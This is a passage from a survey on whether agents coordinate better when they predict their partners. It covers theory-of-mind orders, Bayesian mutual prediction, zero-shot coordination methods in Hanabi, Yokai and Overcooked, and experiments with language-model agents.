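Mu and colleagues' solution is an agent that simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2, tracks which simulation has predicted best, and responds to the next action that simulation predicts. This can work well with a partner of fixed order. Two such agents with identical records could still make the same choice every time, as two fictitious players can, unless something breaks the tie.

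In Lim and colleagues' kitchens, pairs with two order-1 agents did better than pairs with only one. The agents' positions decided who did a job, because the agent further from it gave it up and the nearer one kept it. Two agents can therefore cooperate while reasoning at the same depth if their situations differ in a way that settles who does what.

Reasoning about a partner can help more when one agent has information that the other needs. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender and a receiver that each have to reach a target on a three-by-three grid. Only the sender knows the targets. It moves first and has to use its own route to show the receiver where to go. Unlike the two cooks, the receiver sees its partner's move before choosing its own.

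De Weerd and colleagues counted how many attempts failed before a pair had succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. Some senders preferred the shortest route, and others a short route through the receiver's target.

| Sender's order | Shortest route, receiver order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Through the target, receiver order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 771 | 49 | 290 | 776 | 7 | 109 |
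| 1 | 221 | 139 | 108 | 225 | 85 | 13 |
| 2 | 258 | 52 | 144 | 249 | 0 | 0 |

Two order-0 agents do worse than chance. If the receiver goes to the wrong square, the sender assumes that the same route will send it there again, while the receiver rules that square out. An order-1 receiver understands what the sender now expects, so it goes to the same square the next time it sees that route. After the failed attempt, both agents therefore associate the route with that square.

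With senders that prefer the shortest route, the best pair has an order-0 sender and an order-1 receiver, and raising either agent's order leads to more failures. With senders that prefer to pass through the target, an order-2 sender never fails with a receiver of order 1 or 2, because it can tell which routes the receiver would find ambiguous and avoids them. This works because the receiver knows what kind of route the sender prefers, so both agents can reason from that shared knowledge.

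Higher orders of theory of mind help more consistently when interests conflict. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) found in *How Much Does it Help to Know What she Knows you Know?* that orders 1 and 2 gave a clear advantage over less capable opponents in four competitive games, while order 3 added little. Trading agents in their *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) also gained little from going beyond order 2. In the mixed-motive game of *Negotiating with other minds*, order 1 had limited value, but order 2 helped agents greatly because it let them reason about how to communicate their interests.

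### When common ground is enough

People often coordinate without working out each other's thoughts. Drivers keep to the correct side of the road because they all know which side that is and know that other drivers know it too. This kind of shared knowledge is called common ground. *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) tested whether it lets agents stop modelling their partners.

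Two agents took turns in a cooperative card game. They had to place as many of 98 numbered cards as possible on piles that count up or down, without telling each other which cards they held. Each agent watched its partner and adjusted how eagerly it played cards. It assumed common ground and stopped adjusting once its partner's behaviour and its own score had stopped changing.

The agents' scores rose to between 87 and 90 cards and stayed there after both stopped adjusting. Their cooperative play beat self-centred play by about 2.6 cards. But if one agent stopped adjusting while its partner was still changing, the pair drifted towards self-centred play and scored less. They could return to cooperative play only if an agent started modelling its partner again.

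The experiment shows why each agent needs to be right that its partner has settled on the same convention. An agent that stops looking may also miss a better way of playing. But the experiment doesn't show that common ground can replace reasoning about beliefs, because the partner model simply adjusts how eagerly the partner plays.

### Predicting a predictor

An agent with any fixed order of theory of mind assumes that its partner reasons one step less than it does. Two agents of the same order are therefore always wrong about each other, and raising both by one order doesn't help. Each has to predict a partner that is also predicting it.

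A Bayesian agent can avoid choosing a depth of reasoning about its partner by treating the partner's possible strategies for the whole course of play as types. Its beliefs satisfy the grain-of-truth condition if they give the partner's actual strategy a probability above zero. By Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, agents that meet this condition and choose best responses learn to predict each other with probability one. Their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, though it may not be the best one.

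The condition is hard to meet because each agent's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. Suppose both agents in the L, M and R example think the partner does M at random with some unknown, fixed probability. Unless an agent estimates that probability at exactly 0.6, its best response is to choose one job with certainty. Neither agent then behaves randomly, so neither has its partner's real strategy on its list.

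Adding the missing strategy to agent 1's list doesn't solve this. Agent 1 can now learn the strategy and will change its behaviour in response, and the new behaviour may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it there changes agent 2's behaviour too. The lists have to contain the best responses of agents that use those same lists. John Nachbar argued from 1997 onwards that in games like matching pennies it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs with this property.

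In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young proved a result that holds whatever the players initially believe. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins, and each player knows only its own payoffs.

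The argument is simplest for players that care only about the current round. A rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails, and with random payoffs such a tie has probability zero. Each player therefore chooses one side without randomising. If both could predict these choices, the loser would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

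The theorem extends this to players that plan ahead, and to other two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium.

This argument doesn't apply to games with a common reward. Such a game always has an equilibrium without randomness, because neither agent can gain by deviating from the best joint action on its own. Once a pair settles there, each agent can predict the other perfectly, although the pair can fail to settle, as the cycles in repeated play show. Foster and Young extend a weaker version of their result to any finite game with normally distributed errors in its payoffs, but they draw the errors separately for each player, so the players no longer share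 a reward.

Reflective oracles are a general way to meet the grain-of-truth condition. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability above 0.6?", even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly 0.6, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradicting itself.

Suppose each agent in the L, M and R example asks the oracle whether its partner will do M with probability above 0.6. It does its other job if the answer is yes, and M if the answer is no. Three sets of answers are consistent. In two of them, one agent gets "yes" and the other gets "no", and the pair earns 14. In the third, each agent gets "no" at random 60% of the time. Each then does M 60% of the time, which makes the random answers correct, and the pair earns 11.6 on average.

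In 2016, Jan Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a list of possible environments, some of which contain other Bayesian agents that use the same list. This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which covers almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, because a list of programs can cover only exceptions whose total probability is zero.

The solution has two drawbacks. No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle, and the agents have to consult the same oracle because there are many consistent ones. In the example, the oracle determines who does M, which the agents would otherwise have to decide themselves.

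### Agents that also predict themselves

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues developed an alternative in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including its partner, and treats its own behaviour as separate. Their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole possible universes, each of which includes both the agent's own behaviour and everything around it, so the agent is uncertain about its own future actions too.

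After every step, the agent raises the probability of universes that predicted both its own action and what it then observed. To choose its next action, it estimates what else would probably be true if it took each option, then picks the option with the highest expected reward.

The agent's predictions converge on the truth if its list of possible universes contains the true one. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a list by defining a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and they prove that this predictor exists. Agents that use it predict each other consistently without stopping at any particular order of theory of mind. Their play approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never tries.

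Self-prediction also lets an agent use its similarity to its partner. The list gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents because much of the description covers both. The agent's own choice therefore becomes evidence about what a similar partner will choose.

When two agents share a reward, it can help for an agent to expect its partner to make the same choice as itself. In the climbing game, action *a* looks bad against a partner that picks at random. An agent that expects a matching choice ranks the actions as an optimistic learner would, and chooses *a*. Even if the agent is unsure, *a* is still its best choice as long as it thinks the chance that its partner will match it, rather than pick at random, is above 57%.

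Similarity helps less when the agents have to do different things. If the two identical learners in the L, M and R example understood that they always match, both would choose M every time and earn 10 instead of 9.2. They would still need some difference between them to earn 14.

In Meulemans and colleagues' main examples of cooperation, the agents have conflicting interests. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. An embedded agent reasons that its copy will choose as it does, and that both do better if both cooperate. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and recommends betrayal because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's.

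Cooperation depends less on similarity between the agents when they share a reward. Once both agents choose action a in the climbing game, neither can gain by switching, so even an agent that follows causal decision theory would keep choosing it.

These idealised agents consider every computable universe and plan perfectly, which no real machine can do. The theory gives a standard for consistent mutual prediction but doesn't measure how much reward a practical system would gain from it. Still, Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between these agents and current foundation models, which can predict both their own actions and what they will observe.

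### Is predicting actions enough to count as theory of mind?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that accurately predicts its partner's actions has a theory of mind. Mu and colleagues use the term broadly. They define an order-1 agent's belief as the action it expects from its partner, so this belief needn't involve what the partner wants or knows.

The best-response rule partly supports this usage. It uses only the probabilities of the partner's actions, so two models that give the same probabilities lead to the same choice. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of theory of mind in embodied agents, describes a minimal account of human joint action in which people predict their partner, monitor progress and adjust to make coordination easier. That account doesn't require people to reason about each other's beliefs at ever greater depth.

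Pitliya and colleagues define theory of mind more strictly, as reasoning about what the other agent thinks. They count predicting what the other agent will do as single-level reasoning. The coin game of Raileanu and colleagues also supports this distinction, since agents that predicted their partner's steps still didn't favour their partner's goal colour.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested language models in three conditions and examined their written reasoning. In the symmetric condition, some models coordinated by using simple cues from wording or behaviour instead of reasoning about what the other player knew. Models that did worse across the three conditions used these shortcuts more often, which suggests that the shortcuts don't carry over well to new situations.

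Accurate predictions in familiar situations can't show which kind of model an agent has. The counting agent and the one that tracks beliefs may both be right as long as the onions stay on the same shelf. A test that distinguishes them has to create a situation where the partner's beliefs lead it to depart from its habits. For example, an experimenter could move the onions while the partner is away and vary the shelf where the partner last saw them.

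## Does prediction still help with an unfamiliar partner?

An agent can predict its training partner perfectly and still be wrong about the next partner. Suppose two pairs of agents train separately on the L, M and R example. One pair settles on (L, M) and the other on (M, R), so each pair earns 14. If they swap partners, agent 1 from the first pair does L and agent 2 from the second does R, so they earn 8. In the other new pair, both agents do M and earn 10.

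The self-play score in this example is 14. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) calculates cross-play by averaging the reward over the two ways of mixing agents from two training runs. This gives 9 here when the two runs have settled on different conventions. If every run is equally likely to settle on either convention, two random runs agree half the time, so the average cross-play score is 11.5.

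Cross-play can go much worse when agents rely on signals. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can also decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

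Agents that train together learn to use the light and earn 10, but "on" means a cat in some runs and a dog in others. When the researchers mixed the agents from ten runs, about half the pairings earned 10 and the others lost 10. Bob would have declined to guess if he had known that he couldn't interpret the light.

The same thing happens in larger games. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested 12 separately trained Hanabi agents, which scored 23.97 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves (self-play) and 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that in the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, some agents carrying an onion from the bottom left corner went clockwise and others anticlockwise.

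### Recognising the partner and adapting

One approach is for an agent to work out what its new partner is like and respond accordingly. Researchers call this ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation without a chance to coordinate in advance. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to 2005. Much of the field's work uses lists of partner types.

In *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) divided the problem between two networks. One has memory and predicts the partner's habits. The other chooses an action from that prediction and the current situation. They tested this in a game with a shared reward, where the agent plays ten rounds with a partner whose habits stay the same.

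The agent's riskiest action earns 1 if the partner makes one particular choice and loses 1 otherwise, so on average it beats earning nothing only if that choice is more than 50% likely. A more cautious action earns 0.4 or loses 0.1, so the choice has to be only more than 20% likely. A safe action never loses anything.

The two networks earned more than a single network with memory, except when partners were so regular that both methods did well. They also did better in a grid world with novice, intermediate and skilled partners. Both methods could adapt, so these results support learning the prediction separately but don't measure the value of adapting.

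An agent usually has to train with different partners to learn to recognise them. A common method is to train it with agents from several training runs and with copies saved early in training, which play badly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combined such partners with varied kitchens. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, agents that had trained in varied environments but only with themselves scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

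The method's agent also got the highest average score when 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent, in two kitchens where it had never trained. People rated it the most adaptable. Removing its next-state prediction clearly lowered cross-play scores, which suggests prediction contributed to the result. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, and otherwise used the onion to complete a soup in another pot. But the researchers found that the agent tracks a partner's general skill more than the partner's specific intentions.

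The way an agent learns its predictions can matter as much as having them. The agent PIP, from *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, predicts the actions and location of a partner that is often out of view. The researchers compared several versions in a burrito kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners:

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 163.3 |
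| Basic agent with prediction outputs added to its policy network | 88.7 |
| Better simulated partners in training | 181.6 |
| Separate prediction network | 183.1 |
| Better simulated partners and separate prediction network | 249.0 |

With the basic training partners, the separate prediction network raised the reward by about 20, not much more than the uncertainty. With better partners, it raised the reward by 67. This suggests learning to predict is most useful when the training partners behave in clearly different ways. Adding prediction outputs to the policy network hurt performance, perhaps because learning to predict changed features that the policy needed. PIP prevents its policy and prediction training from interfering in this way, though it also predicts slightly different things.

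In another test, the researchers blocked the predictions from reaching the policy. The reward fell most with partners that spent the most time out of view, as expected if the agent was using the predictions to make up for what it couldn't see. In the test with 66 people, PIP averaged 476.0, compared with 370.4 and 355.7 for the other two agents.

An agent can score well with new partners without adapting to them. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* compared agents' first 20 episodes with a partner to their last 20 and found little improvement on average. An agent may instead have learned a policy that works fairly well with many partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a variety of suboptimal partners and found that this also helped in Overcooked games with 40 people.

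### What a partner can do and what it will do

What an agent learns about a partner in one task may not help it in the next. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the partner's capabilities, which should stay the same across tasks. Their agent records each capability as a yes or no, such as whether the partner can chop vegetables or handle plates.

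After each task, the agent samples 500 possible lists of the partner's capabilities and plans how the team would have done the task under each one. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If more than half of the lists it has kept include a capability, the agent assumes the partner has it. It then uses this estimate to plan the next task.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. The partner could overrule any of the agent's actions that conflicted with its own plan. It overruled about 75% of them at first, but the rate fell below 30% for a partner that could do nearly everything and below 5% for one that could handle objects in only two rooms.

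In Overcooked, the agent got about 80% of ten capabilities right and assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs. But with two of the three kinds of partner, the share of overruled actions hardly changed. Tisnikar and colleagues explain that several plans were about equally good, so knowing what the partner could do didn't reveal which plan it would follow. If both cooks can fetch onions and plates, even a perfect list of capabilities doesn't help predict who will fetch the onion. Capability estimates should therefore help most when the agents' possible jobs overlap only partly.

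People were harder to assess. The researchers recorded 225 games by 15 people, each playing with restricted capabilities. The original method kept fewer than ten lists after five tasks, because people rarely followed the one plan it considered for each list. A second version compared each game with up to 50 plans per list, which reduced the error from 46–75% to 27–39%.

The second version's estimates are still not very accurate. Its errors for two of the three kinds of partner were 29% and 27%. These partners lacked three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that they could do everything would have given an error of 30%. The test also used recorded games, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have improved teamwork with people.

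### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

Another approach is to train agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, so that a new partner has less to predict. Zero-shot coordination aims to do this in a setting where separate developers agree on a training method but not on the policies it produces.

The Other-Play study by Hu and colleagues gives an example with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever, and they get a reward if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. Agents from separate training runs have no reason to pick the same one, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. If they all choose the tenth lever, they always get 0.9.

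Other-Play finds this solution by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth isn't. If J is the expected reward and φ is a relabelling, Other-Play looks for the policies that maximise

average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

Each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode, so two agents can't learn to meet at "the third lever" when that label refers to a different lever for each of them.

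Training with varied partners wouldn't solve this problem. If the partners come from ordinary training, each picks one of the nine levers that pay 1, so choosing the tenth would earn nothing with any of them. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents in Hanabi, but this didn't produce high cross-play scores.

In Hanabi, relabelling the card colours during training raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 alone and to 22.07 when combined with relabelling. Much of the improvement therefore came from better use of information about the cards.

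Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with people.

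Other-Play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Relabelling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention, but a new partner couldn't guess it.

Off-belief learning avoids such codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent assumes that everyone has so far followed a fixed base policy π₀, and that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. Given a history h, it values π₁ at

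Σ P(situation | h, π₀) × (expected reward from that situation under π₁), summed over all possible situations

The simplest base policy acts at random. In the game with the pet, a random Alice is equally likely to turn on the light for a cat or a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so Bob does better by declining. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and agents from separate runs earn 5 together.

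An agent that expected its partner to keep acting at random would end the game for a reward of 1, because showing Bob the pet achieves nothing if he acts at random. Off-belief learning avoids this by assuming that only past actions came from the base policy.

Researchers can repeat the process, using each policy as the base for the next. At the second level, an agent interprets a hint as coming from a partner that gives useful information. In Hanabi, the first level scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and the fourth scored 24.10 and 23.76. Paired with a program that imitated human players, the fourth level averaged 16.00, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

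Off-belief learning is guaranteed to reach the same policy in separate runs only when agents take turns. If two agents choose at the same moment, it can settle on either of two equally good solutions, just as self-play can. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous choices as if one agent chose first, without letting the second agent see that choice.

In the L, M and R example, suppose agent 2 is second in the order. It assumes that agent 1 chose at random, so it chooses M. Agent 1 expects this and chooses L, and they earn 14. But the order is also a convention, and the developers have to agree on it. If (onion, plate) and (plate, onion) are equally good, even an agreed order doesn't help, because the second cook has no reason to prefer either job.

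### The methods that did best in Hanabi

A later method gives agents a larger bonus for varied actions during training, which makes them less likely to settle on an arbitrary code. This high-entropy training nearly closed the gap between self-play (24.48) and cross-play (24.47) scores in two-player Hanabi. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the leading methods in a different card game.

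In Yōkai, players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. Hints can show several colours and don't have to be true. Players score more for ending the game early, but only if the cards are correctly grouped, so they have to judge what their partner's moves reveal.

The main test used two players and nine cards, and agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at. The Hanabi scores come from separate studies:

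| Method | Hanabi, self-play | Hanabi, cross-play | Yōkai, self-play | Yōkai, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.47 | 7.5 | 4.1 |

Other-Play had the lowest cross-play score of the three special methods in Hanabi and the highest in Yōkai. In Yōkai, its lead over high-entropy training was within the margin of error, but its lead over off-belief learning was clear. Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7, although they had to remember the cards.

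The rules for hints may explain why off-belief learning did worse. A Hanabi hint is always true, so it is informative even if the partner chose it at random. In Yōkai, a random partner could put any hint on any card, so an agent that starts from a random base policy learns little from the hint.

Other-Play depends on finding the right symmetries. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues relabelled only the colours, as in Hanabi, the cross-play score fell to 2.1. When they only rotated the board, it reached 4.8. The agents had apparently been using board positions as a code.

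Unfamiliar partners also made agents worse at judging when to stop. When agents trained with ordinary self-play ended a game early, they won 92% of the time with their training partners but only 50% with new ones. For agents trained with Other-Play, the figures were 93% and 83%.

These cross-play tests pair agents that came from the same program, but real partners may come from different developers. To check whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yōkai and kept the 11 that played well in self-play. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. Differences between programs therefore seem to matter very little for Other-Play in this game.

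Players take turns in both Hanabi and Yōkai, so these results are mostly about interpreting past actions. They apply less to two cooks who can't see each other's current choices.

### Adapting to one partner or suiting them all

Avoiding conventions works well when a game has a good solution that doesn't need one, such as the tenth lever or removing the barrier. The L, M and R example has no such solution. If developers can't agree on which agent does M, the best policy that treats both conventions alike is for each agent to do M 60% of the time. This earns 11.6, barely more than the 11.5 from choosing conventions at random.

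Other-Play in its original form doesn't cover this case. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that Other-Play's original definitions leave out both symmetries that swap one agent with the other and agents with different sets of actions. Dividing up jobs often involves that kind of symmetry.

Adapting can do better if the agents play for long enough. Suppose agent 1 plays ten rounds with a partner that always does the same job, which is equally likely to be M or R. Agent 1 starts with M and sees each choice after the round. If it switches jobs whenever the choices don't fit together, it earns 138 on average, compared with 120 if it always does M. Adapting would not help in a single round.

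The same rule fails if both agents use it, because they keep matching. A rule that sometimes stays put works much better:

| When the choices don't fit | Ten rounds with a partner that never changes | Ten rounds with a partner that uses the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 120 | 100 |
| Always switch | 138 | 90 |
| Switch half the time | 136 | 131 |

Switching half the time loses only 2 points with a fixed partner and gains 41 when both agents adapt, so an agent can adapt to its partner and still be easy to work with. Switching only some of the time is the same idea as inertia in fictitious play. The agents don't need to agree in advance on who does what, but they do need compatible ways of adapting.

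*NestRL* (2026) trains agents in levels to prepare them for partners that also adapt. Its second-level agents succeeded more often with adaptive partners than the comparison agents did. To find out how, the researchers recorded when each agent committed to a course of action and looked for patterns such as waiting for the partner or taking the initiative. If one agent commits while the other waits, the two can avoid changing course at the same time.

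People also adapt to their partners, so when an adaptive agent is tested with a person, both sides adapt. Hu and colleagues note that people often create new conventions during a game, which off-belief learning can't do. The tests with people described here were short, such as one game of Hanabi with each bot or two minutes in the burrito kitchen, so pairs had little time to develop their own conventions.

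## Do language-model agents cooperate better when they predict each other?

A language model can predict a partner without special training, because it has learned from text how people do chores and play games. A program gives the model a prompt with the task, the available actions and a record of events so far. The model writes its reasoning and an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the next prompt. To make the agent predict its partner, researchers tell it to write the partner's next action before its own. What a model writes depends on what it has already written, so the prediction can influence the agent's action.

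When an agent learns a partner model through reward, as in LIAM, training improves both the representation of the partner and the policy that uses it. Prompting a language model to predict its partner does not change its weights, so no training signal corrects the agent if it ignores an accurate prediction or relies on a poor one.

### Correct predictions that went unused

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all now several generations old. The models played 1,224 ten-round games in which both players chose simultaneously between two options. In games where one outcome was best for both players, GPT-4 earned 99% of the highest possible score. These games are the closest to a shared reward, but the best choice is so obvious that players have little need to predict each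 other. GPT-4 earned only 80% in games where the players want to make the same choice but prefer different options.

One game of this second kind is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple choose between football and ballet. If both choose football, the player who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. Ballet reverses these payoffs, and both earn nothing if they choose differently. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so it matched its partner only half the time. That earns 50 points over ten rounds, while following the alternation would earn 85.

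The conflict of interest doesn't explain this, because the program alternated whatever GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 would have earned 7 instead of 0 by following it. GPT-4 also detected the pattern. When asked for predictions, it got the partner's moves right from round 5 onward, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game.

GPT-4 did better when it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues call this method social chain-of-thought prompting, and found that it also improved coordination with human players. In the first version of their paper, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 began to alternate from round 6. It would have earned 71 points if it chose its favourite option in every earlier round.

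*Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to one. One of its prompts restates the model's prediction and asks for the best option given that prediction. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 could predict its partner, but it used the prediction only when the prompt connected it to the choice.

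### Two agents in a house

The household experiment of Szlatincsán and colleagues is a much larger test, and prediction usually made the agents worse. A simulated human and a robot did 1,000 tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. The human had 14 types of action and the robot had nine of the same ones. Both agents ran on the same language model and couldn't send each other messages. The researchers varied three things separately:

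- **Seeing the partner's state.** When the agents were in the same room, each received a description of what the other was visibly doing, such as picking up an apple. It also received whatever objects its partner could see at that moment.
- **Sharing object knowledge.** When the agents were in the same room, they combined their records of where objects were. The records didn't show who had moved an object or what either agent intended.
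- **Predicting the partner.** Each agent named its partner's next action before choosing its own.

They tested all eight combinations with four models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and then with prediction:

| Information about the partner | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
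| Shared object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the average change was a drop of 3.9 points. The one increase, of 1.9 points, is smaller than its standard error. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller drops could also be chance. But if prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, such a lopsided result would occur only about once in 2,000 experiments. The comparisons share tasks and models, so they aren't fully independent, but it still seems unlikely that chance explains the overall pattern.

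Seeing the partner's state reduced the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily from 38.2% to 28.1% with DeepSeek, from 44.3% to 33.0% with Gemini, and by three to four percentage points with the two Llama models. Sharing object knowledge shortened tasks by about a quarter with Gemini and DeepSeek but hardly changed their success rates.

Shared object knowledge alone lowered the smallest model's success by 6.6 points and raised its wasted effort from 62.3% to 69.6%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model couldn't infer who was responsible for a change. If a cup appears in an agent's records with no sign that the partner is already dealing with it, the agent may fetch it too.

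The researchers think the extra failures arose because prediction sometimes led agents to leave a job to a partner that they wrongly expected to do it. They didn't test this explanation directly, but duplicated work doesn't explain most of the extra failures, since wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

The agents paid more attention to each other when given the prediction prompt, mentioning their partner in 55–100% of decisions instead of 10–53%. Without the prompt, models that mentioned their partner more often also completed more tasks, but telling every model to write about its partner didn't produce the same success.

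The robot completed 52–61% of the subtasks in every condition and usually finished before the human. This is partly because only the human could do jobs such as washing a cup, and those jobs often had to wait until someone had moved the object. Seeing the partner's state and sharing object knowledge mostly shortened the time the human spent working alone at the end, and hardly changed how the agents divided the work.

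### Recognising an action or anticipating it

The agents in the household decide at different times, so one is usually in the middle of an action when the other makes its prediction. Suppose the human is carrying a cup to the table and will put it down there. If the robot predicts that the human will walk to the table, it has only recognised what the human is already doing.

Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored each prediction in two ways. Under the lenient score, a prediction is correct if it matches the partner's current or next action. Under the strict score, it must match the next action. In the example, "walk to the table" is correct only under the lenient score, while "put down the cup" is correct under both.

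Averaged over all models and conditions, accuracy for the type of action was 16 percentage points lower under the strict score, a drop of more than a third. The best strict result in the main experiment was 35.4% for the type of action alone. When the prediction also had to include the right object, place and other details, the best result was 23.2%.

In a further test with the two Llama models, both agents knew where every object was at all times, and the researchers varied whether they could also see their partner's state. With the larger model, seeing the partner's state raised lenient accuracy by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human, and lowered strict accuracy by 0.3 and 2.8 points respectively. The agents had become better at recognising their partner's current action but not at anticipating the next one.

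Recognition can still prevent duplicated work. A robot that knows the human is carrying the cup has no reason to look for it, whatever the human does next. But if the robot can see the human carrying the cup, it gains little by also writing that down as a prediction.

Besides asking for a prediction, the prompt listed the partner's tools, so any effect could come partly from knowing what the partner could do. That information seems more likely to help than to hurt, but it made the prompt longer. Each agent could write at most 250 tokens (pieces of text) per decision, so reasoning about its partner and writing a prediction left less room to plan its own action.

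The agents had also never trained together or been trained in how much to rely on their predictions. The experiment is therefore evidence about how prediction prompts affect these four models, and much weaker evidence about pairs that learn to predict through a shared reward.

### Checking guesses before using them

An agent can test a guess about its partner before relying on it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a GPT-4 agent that writes several possible descriptions of its partner's strategy. The model predicts what the partner would do under each description, and each correct or incorrect prediction changes that description's score V:

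V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one

The agent treats a description as confirmed when its score reaches 0.7. If the score starts at 0, that takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction after that lowers it to 0.23. When the agent asks the model for new descriptions, it includes its best ones so that the model can refine them. Until a description is confirmed, the agent plans with the newest one.

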